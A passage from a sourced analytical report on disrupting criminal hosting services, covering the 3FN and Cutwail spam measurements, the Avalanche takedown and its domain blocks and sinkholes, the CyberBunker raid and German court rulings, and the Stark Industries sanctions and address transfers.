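On 8 April 2010, the court's final order, *Order Appointing Liquidating Receiver and Entering Permanent Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2010), made the ban permanent, directed the receiver to wipe and sell the servers, and required Pricewert to give up $1.08 million. The FTC had asked for twice as much, a sum roughly equal to the company's entire hosting revenue over at least six years. Ter-Saakov had objected that this sum included payments from lawful customers, and Whyte had wanted better evidence for it.

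### How far spam fell

Marshal8e6 measured a 15% drop in total spam, most of which HITB's *3FN shutdown tied to drop in spam from Pushdo botnet* (2009) attributes to Pushdo, another name for Cutwail. Google measured a 30% drop. Softpedia's *Drop in global spam levels not so significant* (2009) reports that Sophos noticed a small decline in its spam traps but could not yet distinguish it from the usual daily and weekly variation.

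Marshal8e6 and Google also disagreed about how quickly spam recovered. According to SC Magazine's *Spam increased in Q2 despite 3FN takedown* (2009), Marshal8e6 saw spam back at its earlier level in less than a week, while Google's Adam Swidler estimated in early July that it was only about halfway back. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) later put the recovery at less than a month, which is hard to reconcile with Swidler's estimate, made about four weeks after the shutdown.

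The effect on Cutwail itself was much larger. Spamhaus' *Impact on Cutwail of 3FN shutdown* (2009) presents measurements by the CBL, a system that detects spam from botnets, at one large spam trap. The CBL counted two versions of the botnet separately. Cutwail2, the newer version, which sent more spam, disappeared completely for two periods of more than eight hours each. By 9 June it was back to about a quarter of its earlier volume. The older version never disappeared completely, but it had not begun to recover by 9 June.

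However, the collapse was hard to see in the trap's total. Spamhaus explains that McColo's closure had hit the control servers of the five or six largest spam botnets at once, while Cutwail was only one botnet among many. Marshal8e6 also saw less spam from Mega-D after the 3FN shutdown, but Rustock, which HITB calls the biggest botnet, was unaffected.

The expected fall in total spam depends on Cutwail's share of it, which trackers estimated differently. MessageLabs put the share at 45.8% for June, according to InternetNews' *Botnet Blight*. If a botnet loses three quarters of its output, total spam falls by 34% at that share but by only 15% at a share of 20%. Google's and Marshal8e6's figures could therefore both be right for the mail each received.

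### When Cutwail recovered

Dark Reading's *Botnet Alert* (2009) reports from MessageLabs' data that the Cutwail botnet regained up to a third of its volume within hours. InternetNews quotes MessageLabs as writing that Cutwail was "able to recover after only a few hours", which readers can easily mistake for a full recovery. SecureWorks had been tracking more than 400,000 infected computers actively sending spam for Cutwail, and it counted around 150,000 after the shutdown.

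The date of Cutwail's full recovery is uncertain, but MessageLabs' figures suggest it came by the end of June 2009. The botnet's share that month was 45.8%, almost the same as its 46.5% peak in May. If the June figure is an average for the whole month, Cutwail must have made up for the lost days by sending more than its usual share later in June, which would mean it recovered well before the month ended.

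This is weaker evidence than a daily count of Cutwail's messages would be, because a botnet's share can recover while its volume is still low if other botnets are also sending less. By August, MessageLabs estimated that Cutwail's share had fallen to 15% to 20% of all spam.

### Did the operators have spare servers?

MessageLabs measured only the volume of spam, but took Cutwail's quick return as proof that spammers had learned from McColo to keep a backup for their control servers. Spamhaus cautiously attributed the rise in Cutwail2's spam to new control servers at other providers. Neither finding establishes whether the operators already had those servers on 2 June or rented them after losing the old ones.

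The long silences suggest that Cutwail2, at least, had no working backup servers. Bots that knew the address of a second server could have switched to it as soon as 3FN's stopped responding, and spam would not have ceased for more than eight hours. The older version is more likely to have had a backup, since some of its bots kept sending spam throughout and so probably received instructions from a server elsewhere. The 150,000 computers still active in SecureWorks' count could also be evidence of a backup, unless they had gone quiet and then reconnected.

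The operators also probably did not learn to prepare from the McColo shutdown. Srizbi's malware already contained a fallback method when McColo closed, and the shutdown had barely affected Cutwail.

A second provider, Real Host in Riga, went offline that summer, on 1 August. It was believed to house Cutwail's control servers, and MessageLabs reported that Cutwail's activity fell by as much as 90%. Virus Bulletin's *Take-down of rogue ISP sees temporary drop in spam levels* (2009) reports that total spam fell by 38% and recovered in three days, while Google puts the recovery at two days. The 38% drop is about twice Cutwail's estimated share of spam, so either the shutdown also affected other botnets or the estimate was too low.

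After losing 3FN, Cutwail's operators seem to have concentrated their control servers again rather than spreading them across several hosts, since the later loss of one provider silenced nine tenths of the botnet. They also seem to have become faster at replacing the servers. In March 2010 the FTC's presentation called provider shutdowns "a temporary fix" and listed central control servers as no longer required. The claim about central servers was premature for Cutwail, whose bots still took orders from rented ones that August.

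## Avalanche, 2016: seizing servers and blocking 800,000 domain names

In 2009 Cutwail lost most of its output each time a provider hosting its control servers went offline. The operators of Avalanche, a criminal hosting service that ran from 2008 to 2016, avoided this weakness by renting servers from many providers and constantly replacing them. To shut it down, authorities from 30 countries seized servers, arrested suspects and blocked or redirected more than 800,000 domain names on a single day. Nobody had rebuilt the network by early 2020, but infected computers at over two million internet addresses were still trying to connect to it.

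### A hosting service with 59 customers

*Behind the Botnet* (Miedema, 2022) reconstructs Avalanche from about 13 terabytes of server copies, wiretap records and databases that German investigators had collected. Avalanche began as a phishing operation, and the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, attributed two thirds of all phishing attacks in the second half of 2009 to it. Many of the phishing sites ran on hacked home computers, so no hosting company could remove them and defenders had to ask for the domain names to be suspended. Avalanche's operators responded by registering names where complaints had little effect. In 2010, over 70% of their domains were under .kr (South Korea) and .pl (Poland).

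The operators later opened the network to other criminals. Le Pochat, Van hamme and colleagues (2020), in *A Practical Approach for Taking Down Avalanche Botnets Under Real-World Constraints*, describe two services for rent, domain name registration and a layered network of proxy servers. Customers used the proxies to send orders to infected computers and collect stolen data. The network supported 21 malware families, including the banking malware Tiny Banker and the ransomware TeslaCrypt. An estimated one million computers were infected at the time of the takedown.

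Avalanche advertised on Russian-language forums and dealt with customers through its own chat server. A domain name cost $25 or $35 and a configured server $100 to $150. Miedema counted 59 customers, who stayed for an average of 168 days. They spent nearly $60,000 between June 2015 and April 2016. Miedema puts this at $7,500 a month, but spread over those ten months it would be about $6,000. The databases may not cover all of Avalanche's income, but these sums are far smaller than the losses of its customers' victims, which Euronews (2016) puts at hundreds of millions of euros.

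### Why removing one server achieved nothing

Avalanche's machines formed three layers. The first was made up of servers the operators had broken into by exploiting weak passwords. These passed traffic to a second layer of rented servers, which forwarded it to the third, a central control server and the customers' own malware servers. An infected computer connected only to the first layer, so a researcher following its traffic from outside could trace it no further.

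The addresses of the first layer also kept changing. Avalanche used double fast flux, in which the nameservers, which translate domain names into addresses, also ran on first-layer machines with changing addresses. When an infected computer looked up a control domain, its query reached one of these machines, which most likely forwarded it to a second-layer server. That server checked a database and returned the address of another first-layer machine. In one of Miedema's examples, a domain had four such addresses. Blocking one of them removed a hacked server that the operators could easily replace.

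Fast flux pointed a domain name to a new IP address when defenders blocked the old one. Defenders could still suspend the name itself, but the customers' malware also used domain generation algorithms, some of which produced thousands of names a day, so infected computers then tried the next name on the list.

The rented servers in the second layer were harder to replace, so the operators avoided depending on any one supplier. Of the 16 that Miedema identified, no more than two came from the same hosting company. The operators bought domain names through nine registrars, using a database of several thousand invented or stolen identities. One program regularly sent test requests through the proxy servers to find any that had failed. Another checked Spamhaus's public blocklists for Avalanche's domains and had flagged 144 of the 916 in one database. A separate machine connected to the central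 control server every two hours, probably to make a backup.

The test requests passed through every working proxy, so a wiretap on one server could reveal the addresses and functions of others. Miedema considers this a weakness because it made the whole network easier to attack at once.

### Four years of preparation for one day

The German investigation began in 2012 with complaints about ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to release them. According to Miedema, who draws partly on an interview with the prosecutor, the police traced the ransomware emails to a group of servers that changed every week or two. Investigators needed a warrant, often from a foreign court, for each server they wanted to monitor, and the disks they obtained were often encrypted. In 2014 they found a database of 18 million stolen email addresses and passwords, and realised that Avalanche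 was serving many criminal groups. The FBI, which had started its own investigation, joined them in June 2015. Together they identified 16 suspects and two administrators.

The police had good reason to act against the servers and the domain names at the same time. If they had seized only the servers, the operators could have set up a new server and registered the next generated name, and the infected computers would have found it. If the registries had blocked only the names, the operators could have used the remaining connections to distribute new malware with a different algorithm for generating names. Torpig's operators had done this in 2009 after researchers bought their domains.

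The action took place on 30 November 2016. INTERPOL's *‘Avalanche’ network dismantled in international cyber operation* (2016) reports five arrests, searches of 37 premises and the seizure of 39 servers. Hosting companies took another 221 servers offline after abuse notices. Authorities also seized, blocked or sinkholed more than 800,000 domains. INTERPOL counts 30 participating countries, while the U.S. Department of Justice (2016) mentions investigators and prosecutors from more than 40.

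Hosting companies switched off 221 of the 260 servers that went offline, or 85%, in response to ordinary complaints. Avalanche sold bulletproof hosting, but most of its suppliers apparently did not offer it. Like MaxiDed, it used other companies' machines and relied on replacing them faster than anyone could complain. Separate notices would have removed one server at a time, but sending them together, alongside the seizures, left the operators with few machines from which to rebuild.

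The domain names required far more negotiation. Shadowserver's *Avalanche 1,2,3…* (2018), an account by the non-profit group that ran the sinkholes, reports that the first round covered 832,000 names under 60 domain endings in 57 jurisdictions. The German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE worked out which names the malware would generate. Where a court had jurisdiction over a registry, investigators obtained an order. Elsewhere they asked the registry to cooperate. Because a registry can refuse to sell a name, investigators didn't have to buy the names themselves, as FireEye had tried to do with Srizbi's domains in 2008 before it ran out of money.

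### Blocking names that do not exist yet

As with Torpig, anyone who has extracted a domain generation algorithm from the malware can enter a future date and get the names for that day. This fails if the algorithm uses an input that can't be known in advance, such as the currency exchange rates used by the Bedep malware family. None of Avalanche's customers used such an input, so investigators could compute every name that the known algorithms would produce over the coming year. Some names were valid for a single day, while others, such as Tiny Banker's, stayed valid indefinitely.

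Le Pochat and colleagues describe how the authorities handled each domain name. Nearly all the names were unregistered, and the registries blocked anyone from registering them. If a name appeared to have been registered for criminal use, the authorities seized it, usually under a court order, and pointed it to Shadowserver's sinkhole. They left a name alone if it belonged to an innocent owner or another security organisation's sinkhole.

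Innocent owners appear on the list because an algorithm can produce a real word or a plausible name by accident. The Nymaim malware generated short names, including "arbres.com" (French for "trees"), which it would try on 9 March 2018. Matsnu combined dictionary words into names such as "researchmadness.com". Some malware also contained addresses that no algorithm had generated. These belonged to real companies, such as the car rental firm Sixt, and were included to disguise the malware's traffic. Investigators had to examine them too.

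Only a small share of the names already had owners, but most of those owners were innocent. The figures below come from Le Pochat and colleagues, and the 2019 figures are based on their own classification.

| Round | Registered names on the list | Already in other sinkholes | Innocent | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3,719 | 1,177 | 1,397 | 1,145 |
| 2018 | 2,010 | 594 | 1,014 | 402 |
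| 2019 | 8,291 | 2,293 | 4,945 | 1,053 |

If the authorities had seized every registered name in 2017 and 2018, they would have taken 2,411 domains from people who had nothing to do with Avalanche. Owners may then be offline for a long time because the process for recovering a domain is often opaque, and Le Pochat and colleagues found signs that this had happened to owners affected by the Avalanche operation. Overlooking even one malicious name could be worse, because the takedown did not remove malware from infected computers and an operator could use that name to control every machine that tried to contact it.

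Prosecutors at first checked the registered names by hand. The usual methods for spotting malicious domains were little help. Investigators could not look for malware traffic, because criminals had to lose control of the names before any infected computer tried to contact them. They avoided visiting the sites because that might have alerted the owners. They also could not look for the large batches of registrations typical of spammers, since a botnet operator needs only one name at a time.

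Le Pochat and colleagues therefore trained a machine-learning model on the prosecutors' earlier decisions. It used 36 characteristics of each domain, such as its length, its age, how much traffic it attracted and whether the owner gave a valid phone number. The most informative characteristic was the time between the domain's registration and expiry. Innocent owners tend to keep a name for years, while criminals usually register one shortly before the malware will try to contact it and pay for as little time as possible. Criminals could imitate innocent owners by registering names years ahead, but this would cost more and give investigators longer to find them.

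A model trained only on the 2017 decisions missed 23.9% of the malicious names in 2018 and wrongly flagged 12.4% of the innocent ones, because the patterns had changed within a year. The researchers then had people classify 15% of the new names, added these to the training data, and had people check the model's predictions with the lowest confidence. This reduced the errors to 2.6% of malicious names and 2.3% of innocent ones, and the manual work fell by about two thirds. The authorities used the model in the 2019 round, where it saved 76.9% of the work.

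A 2.6% miss rate would still have left about ten of the 402 malicious names from 2018 with their owners. Each would have been useful only to the operator of the malware that generated it, often for only a few days, but that might be long enough to install something new on the infected computers. The model also relied heavily on public registration records, many of which registries started hiding in 2018 because of European privacy rules.

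### The block has to be renewed

The first round covered one year of domain names, but the algorithms kept generating new ones, so the authorities repeated the operation in late 2017 with 840,000 names and in 2018 with 854,000. According to Shadowserver, the authorities had hoped to avoid the third round, but too many computers were still infected. German court orders were no longer available by then, so the organisers relied on American court orders, a supporting letter from the German prosecutor and the cooperation of registries for 78 domain endings.

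In 2019 they processed almost two million names covering the next five years. This brought the total to more than 4.3 million, which Le Pochat and colleagues call the largest domain takedown up to that time. Covering five years at once meant the organisers didn't have to assemble the same coalition every December. They could plan that far ahead only because malware already installed keeps using its old algorithm unless its operator can send it an update.

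The five years ended in late 2024. It is unclear whether the authorities then renewed the blocks or let them lapse. If the blocks lapsed, anyone who knew the algorithms could register a domain name they currently generate and wait for any remaining infected computers to connect. The danger depends on how many of those computers are still running, which the sinkholes can measure only roughly.

### Two million addresses

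Shadowserver published daily counts of the different internet addresses that contacted its sinkholes. The counts rose after the takedown, although the infected computers had lost contact with their operators.

| Period | Addresses a day | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| First year, from December 2016 | About 100,000 | The first round of names |
| Second year, from December 2017 | About 1.3 million | Addition of the Andromeda botnet |
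| August 2018 | Over 2 million | Purchase of one more Andromeda domain |
| December 2018 | About 1.6 million | The third round of names |

Shadowserver's *Goznym Indictments* (2019) reports roughly two million addresses a day in May 2019, and Le Pochat and colleagues report over two million in January 2020.

Most of the increase came from Andromeda, a malware family that spread more than 80 others. Avalanche had hosted it, but Shadowserver's *Avalanche year two, this time with Andromeda* (2017) explains that the first operation left out one family. Miedema identifies that family as Andromeda and says it was left out because a separate investigation was still under way. The two million addresses of 2020 are therefore not comparable with the 100,000 of 2017, and they do not show that the one million infected computers of 2016 had doubled. It is also unclear why the 2016 estimate was so much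 higher than the first year's sinkhole count of 100,000 addresses a day. The estimate may have included Andromeda, or covered computers that connected over a longer period.

The jump in August 2018 shows how much the count of infected computers depends on which domain names the defenders hold. Shadowserver had been unable to obtain one .ru domain in 2017 because an earlier action had taken it off the market. When the domain came up for sale again, Shadowserver bought it, and the daily count immediately rose above two million. The newly counted computers had been infected all along, and a criminal who bought the domain first might have gained control of them. Shadowserver then lost the domain for part of October and November after a mistaken abuse report in Russia, and the count dropped even though the computers were still infected.

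Counting addresses also overstates the number of machines, as it did for Torpig, because internet providers keep assigning customers new addresses. If the error was close to Torpig's daily average of 36.5%, two million addresses a day would correspond to roughly 1.3 to 1.5 million machines. But many computers in an office or household can share one public address, which lowers the count. Both errors probably vary by country and over time, so the figures are better evidence that the clean-up was slow than of how many computers remained infected.

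The counts also depend on the period measured. ATM Marketplace cites a Microsoft count of about two million Andromeda addresses over 48 hours in 2017. Shadowserver's 2018 account gives both 1.3 million and 2.5 million addresses a day for the second round, and the higher figure may describe that round's first days.

However many of these computers there were, criminals could not send them commands through the blocked and sinkholed names. Shadowserver sends daily lists of the computers' addresses to network owners and national computer emergency teams, which can warn the people affected. It called the decline in infections disappointingly slow. The sinkhole count therefore measures how many computers criminals might recover if the blocks failed, and is a poor measure of how much crime they were committing with those computers.

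### The alleged leader's escape

The five people arrested included Gennady Kapkanov, whom Ukrainian police described as the head of Avalanche. Krebs on Security (2016), citing Ukrainian news outlets, reports that Kapkanov allegedly fired a Kalashnikov through the front door as officers prepared to raid the flat in Poltava, then tried to escape from a fourth-floor balcony. Two days later a local court ordered his release. Kyiv Post's *Poltava court releases cyber-criminal suspect* reports that prosecutors had failed to show why he should remain in custody, and that he promptly disappeared.

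The decision caused an outcry. According to RFE/RL, Ukraine's prosecutor general threatened to have the judge removed. Fox Business' *Ukraine police say they've rearrested cybercrime ringleader* mentions allegations of official corruption. Police found Kapkanov in Kyiv in February 2018, and a spokesman believed he had never left the country. Interfax-Ukraine's *Hacker wanted by 30 countries arrested in Ukraine* (2018) reports that he had been using a false passport and that the court in Poltava ordered him held for 60 days. It is unclear how the case ended.

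Avalanche did not come back during the almost 15 months that Kapkanov was at large, so his detention cannot explain why the takedown lasted through that period. Living in hiding may have made it hard for him to run a business that depended on advertising and customer service, but the domain blocks probably explain more. McColo's customers could recover their bots as soon as they had a working server, but a rebuilt Avalanche would have had no way to reconnect its old customers to the computers they had infected. Those customers would have had to start again, and could do so with any host.

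### What happened to the customers

Some of them very likely started again elsewhere, but there is good evidence for only one large case, Andromeda. It kept distributing malware for a year after Avalanche was taken down, until late November 2017, when the FBI, Microsoft and European police acted against its servers and 1,500 of its domains, and authorities in Belarus arrested a suspect. Because the first round of domain blocks had deliberately left Andromeda out, its survival shows that losing Avalanche's proxy servers was not enough to end a botnet whose domains still worked, not that the blocks failed.

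Avalanche's customers also included the operators of GozNym, malware that stole bank logins. Prosecutors announced indictments over GozNym in May 2019, and Shadowserver describes them as a follow-on from the Avalanche operations. It is unclear whether the operators of most of the other malware families gave up, changed hosts or had already stopped before November 2016.

The sinkholes could not have detected such a move because they received connections only from malware that used the known algorithms. An operator who rented a new server, altered the algorithm and infected new computers would not have appeared in the count. A fall in spam can be seen in people's mailboxes whichever host or botnet is responsible, but there is no comparable measure of everything that Avalanche's customers did. The evidence that the takedown cut off existing infections is therefore much stronger than the evidence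 that it reduced crime overall.

Research on other takedowns shows mixed results. *Marked for Disruption* (Ife, Shen and colleagues, 2021) cites a statistical study of providers that hosted spam senders, in which Edwards and colleagues found that most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, but those that included seizures had the most lasting effect. Ife and colleagues also used download records from 12 million computers to follow three malware operations for a year after police and security companies acted against them in late 2015. They found that the operations moved to other infrastructure or carried on despite the takedown. Avalanche's customers had the same options if they were willing to abandon the computers they had already infected.

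## CyberBunker, 2019: a police raid on the building

CyberBunker's operators kept their servers in one building, a former military bunker at Traben-Trarbach in western Germany, whereas Avalanche's were scattered among many hosting companies. Police raided the bunker on 26 September 2019, seized the servers and arrested the operators, which ended the business. Nobody appears to have measured whether the customers' crimes fell after the raid, and the best-known sites hosted there had closed or moved before it.

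### From one bunker to another

Krebs on Security (2019) identifies the owner as Herman Johan Xennt, a Dutchman who had run an earlier host, also called CyberBunker, from a former NATO bunker in the Netherlands. After a fire there in 2002, emergency crews found an ecstasy laboratory. Guido Blaauw, who bought that bunker in 2011, told Krebs that the group failed to get a new business licence and moved its servers to Amsterdam. Blaauw said the group kept telling customers for 11 years that their servers were in the bunker.

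In June 2013 a Dutch foundation chaired by Xennt bought the German site. *BGH (2023)*, the ruling of Germany's Federal Court of Justice in the later criminal case, describes 13 hectares of land and a bunker with five underground floors and more than 300 rooms. The group gradually moved its servers there, while its website suggested that they were still in the Netherlands. Most of the group's internet addresses were registered to a Dutch shell company, so police who looked one up found that company instead of the bunker.

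CyberBunker promised customers a "stay online policy, no matter what!" and excluded only child sexual abuse images and terrorism. The court found that some customers distributed such images anyway. Customers could order from any email address without giving a name, and they paid more than 90% of the rent in bitcoin. Staff left about 80% of abuse complaints unread and ignored most of the others. When they replied, they falsely promised that the abuse would stop, while offering the customer a new address or a paid "stealth service" to hide the old one.

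In a few cases, staff did switch off a server after repeated complaints, but the court found that they did this only because their upstream provider might otherwise have blocked their addresses or disconnected the whole bunker. The building therefore gave no protection against disconnection by an upstream provider, the method that had closed McColo in an afternoon. But using that method during a criminal investigation would have warned the operators, who had already destroyed a customer's hard disk after an official enquiry about a drug market.

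The court traced about €1.03 million in hosting income between January 2014 and July 2018, or roughly €19,000 a month. One customer, the drug market Wall Street Market, was paying €3,735 a month by the end. That was less than 4% of the €100,000 to €150,000 its operators earned each month in commission in 2019, so they could have afforded a much more expensive host.

### The raid and the number of servers

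The raid followed five years of investigation, according to DW's *German court jails operators of darknet cyber hub* (2021). Dark Reading's *Cybercrime Infrastructure Never Really Dies* reports that more than 650 officers took part, including a tactical unit. They arrested the suspects outside the bunker. Police took seven people into custody and were investigating six more.

Press reports from the days after the raid put the number of seized servers at about 200, but disagree about where they were seized. SecurityWeek says some 200 were taken in raids in Germany and other European countries, while Krebs on Security says more than 200 were in the bunker alone. *Cyberbunker 2.0* (Lalji and Ullrich, 2020) cites a later press release in which prosecutors reported seizing over two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of data. Neither that release nor the Federal Court of Justice gives a total for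 the servers, so 200 is only an early estimate.

### What the court could prove

Eight people went on trial in Trier in October 2020. On 13 December 2021 the court convicted all of them of belonging to a criminal organisation. The leader received five years and nine months in prison. DW reports five years and six months, but the appeal ruling confirms the longer term. Six others received prison terms ranging from two years and four months to four years and three months, and the eighth received a one-year suspended sentence.

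The Daily Herald (2021) reports that the court also acquitted all eight of being accessories to about 250,000 crimes committed through the hosted sites. Under German law, an accessory must know the essential features of the crime, including what kind of wrong it is. Being willing to assist any crime is not enough. The anonymity CyberBunker sold to customers also protected its staff from this charge, because the company never asked customers what they stored and the court found no evidence that staff ever looked, although they could have.

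The defendants learned about particular crimes from complaints and police enquiries, but only after the offences they were charged with aiding had taken place. The last Cannabis Road drug sale in the indictment was on 24 August 2014, and the leader found out what the site was two days later. He kept hosting it, but the charges covered only the earlier sales, and he could not be an accessory to those because of something he learned afterwards.

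Prosecutors appealed against the acquittals and lost (Safferling, 2023, *Doppelter Gehilfenvorsatz im Cyberbunker Fall*). In September 2023 the Federal Court of Justice refused to lower the standard of knowledge for internet crime and considered any such change a matter for parliament. Parliament had already made it an offence to run criminal trading platforms, but the law took effect only in October 2021 and could not apply to earlier conduct.

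The defendants' appeals failed too, apart from a €2,700 correction to one confiscation order. The leader argued that renting out servers was an ordinary, neutral service. The judges ruled that hiding customers and obstructing the police were part of what CyberBunker sold, so the legal protection for hosts did not apply. The FTC had made a similar argument against 3FN in 2009, but 3FN's owner never contested it.

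The judges convicted the members of belonging to a criminal organisation but acquitted them of assisting its customers' specific crimes. They found that the members had agreed in advance to keep hosting customers even after learning about their crimes, and had repeatedly done so. Knowingly joining a group with that plan was an offence in itself, whether or not a member had assisted a particular drug sale.

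On appeal, the Federal Court of Justice also rejected the Trier court's calculation that 83.86% of customers used their servers for crime. The Trier court had based the figure on the share of seized servers that held illegal material, but some customers rented several servers, others shared one, and the figure described only the day of the raid. The Federal Court of Justice accepted a less precise finding that criminal activity had taken up the great majority of the rented space throughout.

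### What became of the hosted sites

The ruling abbreviates the sites' names, but press reports identify most of them. The dates in the ruling show that little of the best-known business was still running when police raided the building.

| Service | Time at CyberBunker | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Cannabis Road, a drug market | January to October 2014 | Dutch investigators acted against it on 2 October 2014 |
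| A botnet | Until December 2016 | CyberBunker switched off its servers after a complaint |
| Fraudsters, a forum selling drugs, counterfeit money and false documents | Three periods between August 2016 and March 2017 | Moved to other hosts and ran until February 2018 |
| Orange Chemicals and a second online drug shop | From December 2016 to at least October 2017 | Unclear |
| Wall Street Market | October 2016 to May 2019 | Investigators closed it almost five months before the raid |

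The botnet was probably the one that attacked 1.25 million Deutsche Telekom routers in November 2016. SecurityWeek reports that the attack was controlled from a server in the bunker. This is the only case in the table where CyberBunker itself ended the service.

Dark Reading credits the raid with closing several darknet markets, including major drug sellers. That claim does not fit the dates for Cannabis Road or Wall Street Market, but it may be true of less prominent sites. The prosecutors said that one website seized in the raid listed more than 6,000 darknet sites, including fraudulent lotteries and markets for drugs and weapons. It is unclear how many of those sites were still running in September 2019, or how many reopened elsewhere.

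Some customers depended little on any one host. The operators of the forum Fraudsters, for example, changed providers regularly, sometimes every day, to make it harder to trace. Losing CyberBunker would have cost them little more than the rent they had already paid.

Investigators identified few of the customers from the seized data. Dissent (2021), in *Darknet operators of “cyber bunker” convicted and sentenced in Germany*, reports that a prosecutor counted 227 follow-up cases against customers. Investigators had to drop most of these because they had no leads to the customers' identities. Those customers remained free to rent servers elsewhere, but no one seems to have traced how many did.

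Comparing illicit activity before and after the raid would have been difficult because, as with Avalanche, no single measure covered everything the customers did. Wall Street Market, by one ranking the world's second-largest darknet market, had closed in May, so even a fall in darknet drug sales that autumn would have been hard to attribute to the raid.

### Connections to the old addresses

The police seized CyberBunker's servers but not its internet addresses. Its operators sold about 2,300 of the addresses to Legaco, a Dutch company that trades in them, to pay their legal costs. For two weeks, Legaco sent the incoming traffic to a honeypot (a computer set up to attract and record suspicious connections) at the SANS Technology Institute, a computer security college.

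Lalji (2020), then a graduate student there, analysed the recordings in *Real-Time Honeypot Forensic Investigation on a German Organized Crime Network*. Dark Reading quotes the paper as placing the arrests six months before the analysis, which would date the analysis to about April 2020. In interviews, Lalji said nine months, which matches the paper's publication in June.

The honeypot accepted web and file-transfer connections but sent back at most an empty page, because many of the computers contacting it belonged to victims and a reply might have caused further harm. The researchers were not allowed to inspect email, which the police might still need as evidence. In CyberWire's *Like anything these days, you have to disinfect it first* (2020), Lalji explains that he had too much data to examine in full, so he sampled about four hours a day over seven days.

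Traffic to all the addresses totaled about 2 Mbit/s, less than a typical high-definition video stream. Some requests arrived on a port normally used for web traffic but contained commands from Internet Relay Chat, an old chat system that some botnets use to distribute orders. These requests came from more than 7,000 source addresses and contained close to 2,000 different computer names, such as "Linda PC". The researchers isolated the requests containing one of these names and found that they arrived exactly 90 seconds apart.

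Neither figure is a reliable count of infected machines, because computers change addresses, as Torpig's bots did, and different computers can have the same name. The sample also missed any machine that was switched off during the hours Lalji examined. But the regular requests show that malware was still trying to reach a control server at CyberBunker's addresses about half a year after police removed the servers.

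Other traffic is harder to interpret. Requests still arrived for phishing pages that imitated PayPal, Apple and the Royal Bank of Canada. But most requests for a network of sex-related advertisements came from a search engine, Majestic, rather than from people who had seen them. The most data came from Brazil, much of it from a few large sources.

Lalji found few traces of the drug markets and suggested that this was because the network had been inactive for months. Another likely reason is that visitors reach darknet sites through Tor, an anonymity network that hides the server's internet address, so a market's customers would never have contacted CyberBunker's addresses directly. A market could also move to another host and keep its darknet address, so its customers might not notice.

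Bots that look for a fixed internet address, by contrast, will contact whoever holds it. In the Avalanche case, defenders used sinkholes to receive such connections. After the CyberBunker raid, they went to whoever bought the addresses. A criminal buyer could have tried to send the bots new orders, as Rustock's operators did in 2008 when McColo briefly regained its connection. The 3FN court order had reduced this risk by keeping the host's addresses out of use.

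The study gives no recovery rate. There is no count of the same bots from before the raid, and some of their operators may have abandoned them long before September 2019. Bots that had received the address of a new server would probably have stopped contacting the old one, so the honeypot would have recorded mainly those left behind and could have missed entire botnets that had moved successfully.

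The researchers did not try to warn the owners of the infected computers during the two weeks. Ullrich told CyberWire that such warnings rarely work and that a computer often stays infected for months or years. The next holder of the addresses could thus expect to receive and pay for some of the same traffic. Legaco prepares addresses like these for resale, partly because many are still on blocklists.

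## Stark Industries, 2025–2026: sanctions, a change of name and a server seizure

In May 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Stark Industries, a hosting company run by two Moldovan brothers. The sanctions did not take away its servers or internet addresses, whereas CyberBunker's operators had lost their servers in the raid and later sold their addresses. Stark's addresses had already begun passing to other companies, and the business continued for another year as THE.Hosting. In May 2026 Dutch investigators seized more than 800 of its servers, and by 23 June THE.Hosting had told its customers that it was closing permanently.

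### A London company in front of a Moldovan host

Ivan and Iurie Neculiti set up Stark Industries Solutions Ltd in London on 10 February 2022, two weeks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CORRECTIV's *Hacks and Propaganda* describes Stark as a shell for PQ Hosting, Ivan Neculiti's existing company, which rented out shares of physical servers from €5.99 a month. According to webhosting.today (2026), PQ Hosting had more than 120,000 active customers and operated in at least 38 countries. Ivan Neculiti said Stark gave resellers a neutral name, so that the addresses they used no longer pointed to PQ Hosting.

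The best-known user of these servers was NoName057(16), a pro-Russian group that recruits volunteers to flood European websites with traffic and pays them in cryptocurrency. Over two months in early 2024, Spamhaus found 48 of the group's control scripts, half of them on Stark's servers. But much of the network's traffic was unrelated to attacks. About 35% of its outgoing traffic went to Iran, mainly through VPN services that help people there get around internet blocks.

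Stark also acted on some complaints, whereas CyberBunker refused nearly all of them. It helped researchers remove servers rented by FIN7, a criminal group that steals for profit. However, a former customer of PQ Hosting wrote in *PQ.Hosting (STARK INDUSTRIES SOLUTIONS LTD, formerly MoreneHost) sanctioned by EU* (2025), a thread on the hosting forum LowEndSpirit, that the company responded to a complaint by suspending the customer's server but left the account open and suggested buying another server.

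### The network changes hands on paper

In *One Step Ahead* (2025), Recorded Future, an American company that sells intelligence on cyber threats, reconstructs what happened around the sanctions. It draws mostly on the public database of RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Europe and neighbouring regions.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 March | UFO Hosting, a new Moscow company, appears in the registry |
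| 10–13 April | Stark transfers address blocks used in Russia to UFO Hosting |
| 8 May | Radio Free Europe's Moldovan service reports from a leaked EU document that sanctions on the brothers are planned |
| 13 May | PQ Hosting Plus, a new Moldovan entity, appears in the registry |
| 16 May | Stark's autonomous system, AS44477, now belongs to PQ Hosting Plus |
| 20 May | The EU imposes sanctions on Stark and both brothers |
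| 28 May | WorkTitans, a Dutch company, appears in the registry |
| 29 May | PQ Hosting renames itself THE.Hosting, and address blocks start moving to WorkTitans |
| 24 June | WorkTitans has an autonomous system of its own, AS209847 |

By mid-May UFO Hosting was announcing 21 blocks of 256 addresses each. Seventeen had passed to it from Stark, and three were still in Stark's name.

WorkTitans presented itself as a recruitment firm, but the job search on its website did not work. In September 2025 KrebsOnSecurity published the company's incorporation papers, which showed that it was founded in 2019 and linked it to a Dutch businessman, Youssef Zinad. Zinad also appeared as a contact for MIRhosting, a Dutch hosting provider that had been one of Stark's two main connections to the rest of the internet. The EU had not imposed sanctions on MIRhosting.

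Recorded Future found the same email address in the registry accounts used to manage the records of UFO Hosting, PQ Hosting Plus and WorkTitans. It traced the email address to a Russian network operator with links to a company that sells registration services. The transfers of IP addresses from Stark to all three firms are much better evidence that they belonged to one business than the shared administrator is, since unrelated firms might have hired the same contractor.

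### How the machines could stay where they were

Routers forward traffic by following the announcements that networks make to one another, without checking the registry entry that records who holds a block of addresses or an autonomous system number. When AS44477 passed from Stark to PQ Hosting Plus, the network could therefore keep announcing the same addresses to the same carriers. Nobody had to move a server, and customers did not have to change any settings.

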